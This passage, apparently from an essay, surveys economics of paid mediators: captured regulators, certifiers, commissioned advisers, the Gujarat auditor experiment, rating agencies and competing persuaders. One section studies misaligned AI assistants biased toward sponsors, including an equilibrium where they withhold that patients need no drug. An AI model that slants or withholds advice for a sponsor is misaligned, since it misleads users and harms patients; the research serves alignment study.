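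All of this assumes the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. Otherwise a reward of 5 would give the supervisor a reason to frame innocent firms or threaten to do so.

The principal can also reduce what the firm has at stake. This is the main recommendation of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991), which studies how regulated firms capture their regulators. Suppose a firm's costs may be 10 lower than the government thinks. If the government pays a fixed price, the firm keeps all 10. If the government lets it keep only 40% of any saving, the firm's rent is 4, and a reward of 2 keeps the agency honest. But the firm then has less reason to cut its costs. Tirole reaches a similar conclusion about organisations in his earlier paper. They tend to run on impersonal rules, even when the people in the middle know enough to use discretion well, because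 a supervisor with no discretion has nothing to sell.

The parties can also collude with one another without the mediator. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort added this possibility to mechanism design in papers of 1997 and 2000. After the principal announces its rule, a third party working for the colluders proposes a side contract that fixes what each will report and what they will pay each other. But the colluders also have secrets from one another, so the side contract must satisfy its own truth-telling constraints. This makes collusion less effective, much as the loss in transfer makes bribery less effective. If the parties' private information is unrelated, the principal can often do as well as if they could not collude. If it is correlated, the principal could, without collusion, check each report against the others and leave the parties almost no rent. Collusion takes away much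 of that advantage.

### A certifier that sells silence

A mediator can serve the people who pay it without lying. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies certifiers who test sellers' products and choose what to tell buyers. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the surplus.

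Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. Buyers compete, so they pay the quality they expect on average. A certifier charges 1/2 and certifies everyone who pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, a seller who refuses gets nothing. A seller who pays can sell at 1/2, the average quality, and so breaks even after the fee. Every seller pays, buyers learn nothing, and the certifier keeps all the money buyers spend.

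A certifier that told buyers the exact quality would earn much less. If it charged a fee $F$ and sellers below some quality $t$ stayed out, an uncertified product would be worth $t/2$ on average. The seller at the threshold is indifferent when $t-F=t/2$, so $t=2F$, and the certifier earns $F(1-2F)$ per seller in the market. The best fee is 1/4, which the better half of sellers pay. The certifier then earns 1/8 per seller in the market, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing.

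This result depends heavily on what buyers think of a seller who refuses certification. If they assumed an uncertified product was of average quality, nobody would pay 1/2 for a certificate that conveys nothing. In this example, the certifier's silence does no harm beyond moving money from sellers to the certifier, because every product sells anyway.

The damage comes when sellers choose how good to make their products, since few will spend money on quality that buyers can't see. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* finds that a certifier raises quality in this case, but not to the level that sellers would choose if buyers were fully informed. Bribery also becomes a problem, because once certificates have to be informative enough to reward good producers, bad producers will pay for them. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a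 certifier who reveals nothing, because there is no better certificate to buy. In some cases a deliberately noisy rule works better than full disclosure, because it makes honest certification more attractive to good producers and so keeps the certifier credible.

### Advisers on commission

Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani have studied financial advisers and doctors who take money from the companies whose products they recommend. In Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, a customer must choose between products A and B, and only the adviser can tell which is likely to suit. The adviser earns a commission $f_A$ or $f_B$ on a sale. An unsuitable sale costs the adviser $w$, which may be a fine, a loss of future business or a bad conscience. If the adviser thinks A is suitable with probability $q$, recommending A is worth $f_A-(1-q)w$ and recommending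 B is worth $f_B-qw$. The adviser therefore recommends A whenever $q$ is above

$$q^*=\frac12-\frac{f_A-f_B}{2w}.$$

For example, if A pays \$60, B pays \$20 and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser \$100, the threshold is 0.3, so the adviser recommends A even to a customer for whom B is the better choice with probability 0.69. Only the difference between the commissions matters, so the advice would be unbiased if both products paid \$60 or both paid \$600. Two firms with the same costs end up paying the same commission. Both commissions rise when the adviser cares less about suitability, but the advice stays unbiased.

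A firm with lower costs earns more on each sale and pays a higher commission. Some of the resulting bias is useful, because when two products are almost equally suitable it is better to sell the one that costs less to provide. Suppose a doctor can prescribe treatment A, which costs 20 to provide, or treatment B, which costs 32. Each is worth 100 to a patient it suits and 40 to one it doesn't, and the doctor's belief $q$ that A suits the patient is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Total gains are largest if the doctor prescribes A whenever $q$ is above 0.4, which is 60% of the time. Patients in this example are wary, meaning that they know doctors take commissions and correctly work out how much this affects the advice. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following shares of patients who receive treatment A.

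| | Doctor cares little ($w=2$) | Doctor cares more ($w=20$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commissions | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Disclosed commissions | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| No commissions | 50% | 50% |
| Largest total gains | 60% | 60% |

Disclosure lowers commissions, from about 57 to about 42 in the first column. A firm that secretly raises its commission sells more at the same price. If patients can see the increase, they trust the recommendation less and the firm has to cut its price. This discourages the low-cost firm more, because it has more customers and so loses more from a price cut. When the doctor cares little, hidden commissions send too many patients to A, and disclosure corrects this. When the doctor cares more, too few patients get A to begin with, and disclosure makes matters slightly worse. A ban is the worst policy in both columns.

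This is a real but narrow argument against banning commissions. It is based on total gains as the measure of success, and patients get none of those gains, since in every row they pay exactly what the recommendation is worth to them. It also depends on patients being wary. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) show in *Financial Advice* how much changes when customers naively believe the advice is unbiased.

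Suppose a customer can buy one product or nothing. The product costs 35 to provide and is worth 100 if it suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't, and a wrong recommendation costs the adviser 20. A naive customer thinks the adviser recommends the product only when it is more likely than not to suit. It would then suit 75% of the time, so the customer will pay 75. At that price, the provider does best by paying a commission of 10, which leads the adviser to recommend the product whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being suitable. The product is then worth 62.5 to buyers on average, so they lose an average of 12.5 each. A tenth of all customers buy something that is worth less to them than it costs to provide. If customers were wary, the price would be about 67 and the commission about 6, and buyers would break even.

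Naivety also helps explain why advice so often appears to be free. A naive customer expects to buy half the time, so a provider and adviser who cut the upfront fee by \$1 can add \$2 to the price without putting the customer off. Three quarters of customers end up paying the extra \$2, so each \$1 given up brings in \$1.50. An honest adviser who charges a fee can't match an offer that looks this good. When customers are naive, Inderst and Ottaviani therefore favour disclosure if it makes customers aware of the bias, and caps or bans if it doesn't.

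Survey evidence suggests that many customers are naive. In a survey of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought investment products, more than half thought that advisers, or the staff of a company selling its own products, gave completely independent advice. Only a minority believed that the person who sold them the product had received a commission or bonus. But commissions can pay for effort as well as bias. According to *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011), they can be a good way to get an adviser to find out which product suits a customer, provided that the customer is wary.

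Even wary customers cannot undo the bias. They know how much a recommendation is worth on average, so they can avoid overpaying. But when the adviser recommends A, they can't tell whether A has a 90% chance of suiting them or a 35% chance.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they choose and pay. As safeguards, no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly \$480), when an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

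Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
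3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, the engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as within them. The new system cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

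The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors cheated. Under the old system, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
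| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay, back-checks | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest people.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly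 changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but this compares one year with the next rather than two randomly chosen groups.

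Under Tirole's condition, the bonus alone should not have stopped bribery. An accurate auditor earned at most 17,500 rupees (about \$350) more than an inaccurate one, and a plant facing closure would surely have paid more than that for a clean report. One likely reason that reporting improved anyway is that factories had not needed to offer a separate bribe under the old system. They could hire an auditor known to be lenient, and the fee served as the bribe. Once someone else chose the auditor, a factory had to make a corrupt offer to a stranger who might face a back-check.

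### When reputation keeps a paid mediator honest

Reputation does much to deter a paid mediator from taking bribes only if lies come to light fairly often and the people who control the mediator's future income want honesty. Defenders of paid mediators often say that a mediator who depends on its reputation won't risk it for a bribe. If a lie comes to light with probability $d$ and then costs the mediator future income worth $V$, the mediator will refuse any bribe smaller than $dV$.

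In one version of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser who makes one unsuitable sale loses the licence, or the trust of all customers, and earns nothing from then on. The value of future commissions then replaces $w$ in the formula for the bias. Suppose each sale pays 10 and the adviser's recommendations are right three quarters of the time. Future commissions are worth 27.7 to an adviser who values next period's income at 90% of this period's, and 8 to one who values it at 50%. If one provider raises its commission to 20 for a single sale, the more patient adviser recommends its product when it has at least a 32% chance of being suitable, while the less patient one recommends it to every customer.

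So reputation reduces the slant without removing it, even in a model where everyone learns after each sale whether the product was suitable. Buyers of pensions and mortgages rarely find out so quickly. If advisers care a lot about future business, disclosure does more harm than good in this model, for the same reason as in the right-hand column of the table of treatments. Ottaviani says in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* that disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but that most brokers do care about theirs.

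In Gujarat, concern for reputation mostly pushed auditors toward leniency. The factories controlled the auditors' future income, and many of them wanted leniency, so an honest auditor could lose business. The rule against auditing the same plant for more than three years did not help, because a lenient auditor could take that reputation to the next plant. However, a companion study by the same researchers found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in this market. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because most take their fees from the companies they rate. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

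Long relationships can also make corruption easier. No court will enforce a secret deal, so each side has to trust the other to keep it, and repeated dealings build that trust. Tirole suggests that this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants from post to post. A mediator who has worked with the same party for twenty years can rely on that party to return favours, even though the mediator may also have a reputation to protect.

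Reputation is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the people who could be misled choose the mediator and soon find out whether it was right. A patient choosing a dentist for a toothache comes close to this. When the party with something to hide chooses the mediator, reputation is likely to make the bias worse.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

On this view, the remedy is to take both the payment and the choice of mediator away from the party that gains from a slanted report. Changing only one may achieve little. If a central fund had paid Gujarat's auditors but factories had still chosen them, the factories would have kept looking for lenient ones. If the regulator had assigned auditors but left their fee at 24,000 rupees, they could not have afforded to take the measurements. Without back-checks, auditors would probably have kept any extra pay for themselves. Duflo and colleagues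 estimate that the whole package cost about \$1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about \$7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

The remedy works only if whoever controls the central fund wants the truth. Gujarat's regulator wanted it at least enough to run the experiment. In a dispute between two governments, nobody in that position may want the truth, and whoever controls the fund becomes the next target for capture. The people who check the mediator's work also become targets. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the auditors' work might have started to collude with them over a longer period.

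It also requires that somebody else can measure the truth. An engineer can return to a factory chimney ten days later and measure again, but nobody can check an adviser's judgement that a pension suits a particular customer in the same way. Inderst and Ottaviani suggest giving such customers a generous right to cancel, so that the company that paid for the bad advice loses money when they do. This works only if customers discover their mistake. A driver in Chicken who obeys an instruction to yield, and sees the other driver dare, can't tell whether the mediator drew that outcome by lot, as its rule required, or took money to choose it.

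## The case that rivalry keeps mediators honest

A mediator paid to favour one side can hide this from the party it misleads, but a rival mediator may know the truth and have a reason to tell it. In court, for example, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, neither of them neutral, and expects each to bring out what the other leaves out. If the same holds for mediators generally, people only need access to several mediators with different interests, not a neutral mediator or a central funder who wants the truth.

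### Several persuaders and one listener

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) add a defence lawyer to their earlier prosecutor example. As before, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor alone gets 60 convictions. A defence lawyer alone would investigate nothing, because the judge would acquit everyone without an investigation. When both lawyers investigate, the judge learns the truth about every defendant.

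Suppose the evidence leaves the judge unsure. If she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, she is about to convict, so the defence lawyer gains from any further inquiry that might clear the defendant. If she thinks guilt is less likely, she is about to acquit, so the prosecutor gains from further inquiry. One of them therefore always wants to reveal more, until all the evidence is out.

In the general model, each information designer can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no designer would gain by revealing more. With at least two designers, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because when two of them disclose everything, neither can hide anything by acting alone. This holds even if both would much rather disclose nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that prediction unappealing and suggest looking at the least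 informative equilibrium instead.

Shared interests matter a lot by that standard. Suppose the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the judge has to decide whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers worry that the answer would help terrorist groups train their members. When the strength of this worry is $c=16$ in the paper's notation, both are content to leave the judge believing there is a 25% or a 75% chance that the confession was legal. In the least informative equilibrium, she gives the wrong verdict in 25% of cases, compared with 30% if she hears only the prosecutor. If the lawyers worried enough, neither would reveal anything.

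Competition can even make the listener worse off. In another of their examples, a listener wants to know two facts, one a hundred times as important to her as the other. Two advisers with identical interests would both prefer to reveal only the important fact. But if both reveal only the unimportant one, neither can undo the other's disclosure, and once that fact is out, they gain nothing by revealing the important one too. The listener's payoff is then 0.51, compared with about 1.01 with either adviser alone.

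Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general, and identify the condition that settles it. The condition is that each designer can bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others reveal. When it holds, rivals never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded, and adding a designer never strictly reduces what the listener learns. (In the example of the two facts, the listener learns something different, but not strictly less.) The condition can fail if, for instance, the designers' evidence comes from separate noisy sources, or one of them has evidence that the others lack.

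Fei Li and Peter Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders*, give counterexamples in which an extra designer reduces what the listener learns. This can happen if the designers speak in turn, can't correlate their evidence, or choose at random between rules. When designers speak in turn, the first may keep quiet to avoid provoking the second. Suppose a company's drug works with probability 1/2, and a patient will buy it only if she sees proof. A sale is worth 1, so a company on its own would publish its trials and earn 0.5 on average. Now add a rival who speaks second and can publish the drug's safety record. With probability 1/2 the record is bad, and if the patient sees it, she refuses the drug and the company loses 2 in other sales. The rival will publish the record if the company proves that its drug works, so the company would now lose 0.25 on average by publishing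 its trials. It therefore says nothing, the rival has no reason to publish either, and the patient learns less than she would have from the company alone.

In practice, speaking in turn may not do much harm. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*) found that two competing senders who spoke publicly and in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did. In theoretical work, Au and Kawai (*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, 2020) find that when senders compete for the same customer, each discloses more as the number of senders grows, and everything in the limit.

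### Rivals in a chain

All of this assumes that each rival can reach the listener directly. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence passes through a clerk, who can blur it but can't add to it. A clerk who wants acquittals will blur everything, so the judge keeps her initial belief that guilt is 30% likely and acquits everyone. She learns nothing, whereas she learned everything when a defence lawyer with the same goal as the clerk could address her directly.

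Some clerks do help. Suppose a clerk thinks a conviction is right only if guilt is at least 75% likely, and the prosecutor has to choose the investigation first. Half of the people convicted under the prosecutor's favourite investigation are innocent, so the clerk would blur it. The prosecutor therefore chooses a more accurate investigation, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones.

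| How the judge gets evidence | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 30 |
| From the prosecutor only | 60 | 30 |
| From the prosecutor and the defence lawyer separately | 30 | 0 |
| From the prosecutor, through a clerk who wants acquittals | 0 | 30 |
| From the prosecutor, through a clerk with a 75% standard | 40 | 10 |

*Mediated Persuasion* (Kosenko, 2020) studies this kind of mediator and finds that it never benefits the sender but sometimes benefits the receiver. In Kosenko's model, the sender and mediator choose their rules at the same time, and the receiver gains from a mediator who wants more disclosure than the sender does, but less than full disclosure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022) allows a chain of mediators, but again only the original sender supplies information, and the mediators can only garble it. Adding mediators to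 a chain is therefore very different from adding rivals who speak to the receiver separately. An AI assistant that summarises what other assistants have said is in the same position as the clerk.

### A market of misaligned assistants

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply the courtroom idea to AI. They use a game to study whether a user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned assistant from several assistants that all have the wrong goals.

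1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will respond at every point in a conversation. This represents training a model and releasing it.
2. The user, who might be a doctor, learns all the rules and decides how to question the assistants.
3. She talks to each of them privately and then chooses an action, such as a prescription.
4. Each provider receives a payoff that depends on her action and on the true state of the world, such as the patient's condition.

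The main assumption is market alignment, which means that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own goal. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's payoff from action $a$ in state $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ the payoff of provider $i$. The market is aligned with error $e$ if there are non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

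$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le e.$$

No single provider's goal has to be close to the user's. Suppose each of two assistants values the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor must prescribe one of the two drugs, the average of the two goals is health plus 0.2 whichever she chooses. The constant removes the 0.2, so $e$ is zero.

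The theorem is that in every equilibrium, the user gets within $2e$ of the benchmark $B$ that a perfectly aligned provider would give her. To prove it, suppose that, starting from any equilibrium, one provider alone switches to the rule that is best for the user. She can ignore the other providers, so she now gets at least $B$. If the rule gives her enough information to find her best action, she takes that action, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.

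In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. This gives one inequality per provider. We can multiply each by that provider's weight and add them up, which shows that the weighted average of the providers' payoffs can't be higher after a switch than in equilibrium. That average is within $e$ of the user's own payoff, apart from the constant, so

$$B-c-e\;\le\;\sum_i w_i U_i^{\text{switch}}\;\le\;\sum_i w_i U_i^{\text{equilibrium}}\;\le\;u^{\text{equilibrium}}-c+e.$$

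The constant cancels, and the user's equilibrium payoff is at least $B-2e$. If her payoff were more than $2e$ below $B$, at least one provider would gain by telling her what she needs to know.

### The two-drug example

The guarantee weakens if the doctor can also choose to prescribe nothing. Both assistants are biased towards selling a drug, so the average of their goals favours either drug over no drug by 0.2. The best constant splits this difference, which leaves an error of 0.1. If both assistants have the same sponsor, the average favours that sponsor's drug by the full 0.4.

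| Sponsors | Doctor's options | Error $e$ | Guarantee falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Drug A or drug B | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Drug A, drug B or no drug | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Same | Drug A, drug B or no drug | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These are worst cases, but patients can be harmed. Suppose half of patients need a drug and half don't. Going without a needed drug lowers a patient's health by 0.6, and taking an unneeded one lowers it by 0.15. There are two drugs, each equally likely to suit the patient. The doctor knows which one would, while the assistants know only whether the patient needs a drug. A prescription is then worth 0.2 to each assistant on average, which is more than the harm of 0.15. Neither assistant gains by revealing that a patient needs nothing, so silence is an equilibrium. The doctor prescribes for everyone, and patients lose 0.075 on average.

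If an unneeded drug did more than 0.2 of harm, either assistant would do better to speak up. If they had the same sponsor and only that sponsor's drug was in question, both would stay silent about harm of up to 0.4. In each case, the guarantee falls by exactly the threshold amount.

Patients do better if the assistants also know which drug the doctor would choose. When the doctor would choose drug A, drug B's assistant earns nothing from the prescription but still cares about the patient's health, so if she needs no drug, it reveals that. Two assistants that both want to make a sale can therefore expose each other, as long as each can see when the other is about to make one.

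### What the theorem assumes

One strong assumption is that providers can commit to how their assistants will behave. Collina and colleagues argue that this suits today's language models, which are expensive to train and stay fixed once released. They expect it to fit less well as AI agents start to remember past sessions and change over time. If providers can't commit, their assistants' answers are cheap talk and the proof doesn't apply.

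The user must also know every provider's rule, question the assistants in the best possible way and draw the right conclusions. In this model, all the providers have the same information, so any of them could reveal what another hides. The providers must also reach an equilibrium, which may be hard. Hossain and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that even finding one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general.

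Providers must respond to each other as well as have opposed biases. Collina and colleagues show why with another judge, who initially puts the probability of guilt at 2/3. Her prosecutor and defence lawyer do not know about each other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer gives her evidence that clears all the innocent and half of the guilty. After reading both reports, she is still wrong one time in three, as often as if she had convicted everyone without advice, even though the lawyers' goals add up exactly to hers and $e$ is therefore zero.

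In one of two variations that relax some of the assumptions, the user tests all the assistants and then relies only on the best. The same $2e$ guarantee holds, even if no assistant could tell her everything she needs, because a provider can win her over by offering slightly better advice. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also finds that two senders are enough for full disclosure when the receiver listens to only one. In its model, the senders are slightly unsure of each other's preferences, and each might want exactly what the receiver wants.

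In the other variation, the user reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes chooses a worse action by mistake. This is more realistic, but the guarantee requires very long conversations. With three possible actions, the formula requires more than $10^{17}$ rounds before its error from imperfect communication falls below a tenth of the payoff scale. Real conversations might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show this.

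### Tests of market alignment

Market alignment could arise in two ways. Commercial biases might cancel, as in the example with two drugs. Or every developer might aim at the user's goal and miss in a different direction. For the second case, the paper gives a formula for how many assistants are enough. With three actions and three states, 295 assistants bring $e$ down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula requires the assistants' errors to be independent, which is doubtful for models trained in similar ways on similar data.

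Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model does. For ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, a language model stood in for the person and was instructed to judge 1,000 scenarios by common sense. The assistants were the same model with 100 rewordings of those instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single assistant's. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the target was the average human rating, and the best weighted average cut the squared error by about 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single assistant on MovieLens, so the weights matter. The results were similar when the assistants had distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

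Another test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from real people and nine language models. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that mixtures can be closer to a person than any one model is, but they are weak evidence for the theorem's assumption, which requires a small error for every action and state. The tests measured average squared error, and a 52% cut in squared error is only about a 31% cut in the typical size of the error. More importantly, the theorem concerns what providers want users to do. We can learn little from a model's answers to an opinion survey about whether its provider gains when a user buys a particular drug, and none of these tests involved a provider with money at stake.

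The paper's simulations are closer to the theory. The researchers set up small games with up to six providers and a handful of states and actions, and computed the worst equilibrium for the user. Her payoff never fell below the bound, occasionally equalled it, and was usually well above it. In most cases, going from one provider to two improved her payoff significantly. But the players were tables of numbers, so the simulations can't show whether real companies would reach such equilibria.

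### Many users, and no rivals

Real assistants serve many people with different goals, and disclosing information to one person may have effects elsewhere that the provider dislikes. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares assistants that can treat each user differently with anonymous ones that follow the same rule for everyone.

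Suppose a piece of news is worth 1 to each of two users, Ann and Bob. One provider gains 1 when Ann benefits and loses 2 when Bob does, and the other provider has the opposite preferences. If each provider must tell both users or neither, telling them leaves it worse off by 1, so both providers stay silent. If the providers can tell one user at a time, the first tells Ann and the second tells Bob, and both users learn the news.

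Collina and colleagues prove a general version. With personalised assistants, a fairly weak form of market alignment ensures that every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share. With anonymous assistants, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing. A stronger condition, in which each relevant provider's goal is close to a weighted sum of its users' goals, rules this out under some further assumptions. In OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users, the errors under the stronger condition were about 40% larger than under the weaker one.

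This is a surprising argument for personalisation, which people often fear as a tool for manipulation. The argument depends on rivalry, since a lone provider could use what it knows about each user to exploit her individually. It also requires each user to understand the rule that applies to her, which is harder if nobody else's experience with the assistant resembles her own.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study how much a user can gain from a misaligned assistant that has no rival. The user has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the assistant wants her to answer yes as often as possible. Under the rule that is best for the assistant, the user can gain at most half of the gap between guessing without advice and knowing everything. This means she never gets more than 1.5 times as many answers right as she would alone.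 If the questions are unrelated, she gains nothing. The single prosecutor is an example, since the judge was wrong 30% of the time with or without the prosecutor's evidence.

### Rating agencies and the party that chooses

Credit rating agencies are the main counterexample to the idea that rivalry keeps mediators honest. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agencies that rate it, while investors rely on the ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) shows that ratings in such a market can be too high even if every agency is honest, because the issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the best.

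Suppose each agency's rating is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low, independently of the others. With a single agency, ratings are right on average. If an issuer can choose the higher of two ratings, the published rating is too high three times in four, and half a notch too high on average. With three agencies the average excess is 0.75 of a notch, and with five it is 0.94. Investors who take ratings at face value therefore overpay more as the number of agencies grows. The problem is worse for complex bonds, on which honest agencies often disagree, than for simple ones, on which their ratings hardly differ.

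*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), models credit rating agencies that can deliberately inflate their ratings. An agency weighs the fee it would earn now against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails. Issuers buy only favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can make this market less efficient because it gives issuers more opportunities to shop around. Ratings inflation is worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agency.

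Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn examined how the two incumbents' ratings of companies changed with Fitch's market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the incumbents' ratings were higher, matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

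But Fitch's share may have grown most in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. So it is uncertain whether Fitch's growth caused ratings to rise, but neither study found the improvement that a simple argument for competition would predict.

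The courtroom model gives the opposite result because the judge hears everyone. In the ratings market, a harsh agency can't expose a lenient one if the issuer declines to publish the harsh rating. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro would bring the market closer to a courtroom by making issuers pay for a rating before they know what it is and making agencies disclose every rating they produce.

### When rivalry is likely to work

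Rivalry helps most when the person who could be misled chooses the mediators. If the party with something to hide chooses them, more rivals mean more chances to find a lenient one. Gujarat's factories could already choose among many auditors before the experiment, and this did not make the audits honest. Either party could choose an AI assistant. A patient who picks her own is like the judge, while a shop that picks the one on its website is more like a bond issuer.

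It also matters whether people consult more than one mediator. They needn't do so for every decision, since the theorem still holds for a user who tests all the assistants once and keeps the best. But testing requires her to find out how good the advice was, which is easy for restaurant recommendations and hard for pensions. An expert reviewer could compare the assistants for her, but would then be another mediator that a sponsor might pay. If she does consult several assistants, each one's answer must reach her through a channel that the others can't edit.

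Finally, the mediators' biases must oppose one another. Rival drug companies disagree about which drug a doctor should prescribe, but may all prefer that she prescribe something. Similarly, every provider that earns money from purchases gains when users buy more, so adding more such providers doesn't offset this bias. Sponsors can also remove the opposition by paying several assistants at once. In the two-drug example, one assistant with no sponsor would reduce $e$ to zero, because the weighted average could put all its weight on that assistant. For a doctor who consults it, keeping one assistant free of sponsors would therefore help more than limiting what the others can accept.

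## The case for binding the mediator to its announced rule

Competition between mediators cannot protect the parties when there is only one mediator, such as the auctioneer in an auction or the mediator that the drivers follow in Chicken. Another way to protect them is to leave the mediator's interests unchanged but ensure that it cannot profit from secretly breaking its own rule. Most of the theory comes from auctions, where the temptation to break the rule is easy to measure.

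### Cheating with an innocent explanation

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because the bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose the bids are 80 and 50. The winner should pay 50, but the auctioneer reports a rival bid of 79 and charges 79. The winner can't tell, since a rival could well have bid 79, and the loser sees only that they lost.

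Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, mention an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted doing this to an elderly customer who trusted him and bid by mail. Their general definition assumes that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. Each bidder sees only that conversation, whether they won and what they paid. Let $o_i(S,\theta)$ be what bidder $i$ sees when the auctioneer follows strategy $S$ and the bidders' private values are $\theta$, and let $S^*$ be the strategy of following the announced rule. A deviation $S$ is undetectable if, for every bidder $i$ and all values $\theta$, the other bidders could have had some values $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for which

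$$o_i\big(S,(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\big)=o_i\big(S^*,(\theta_i,\hat\theta_{-i})\big).$$

An auctioneer's deviation from the announced rule is undetectable if everything each bidder sees could also have happened with an honest auctioneer and different rivals. A mechanism is credible if no undetectable deviation raises the auctioneer's expected payoff.

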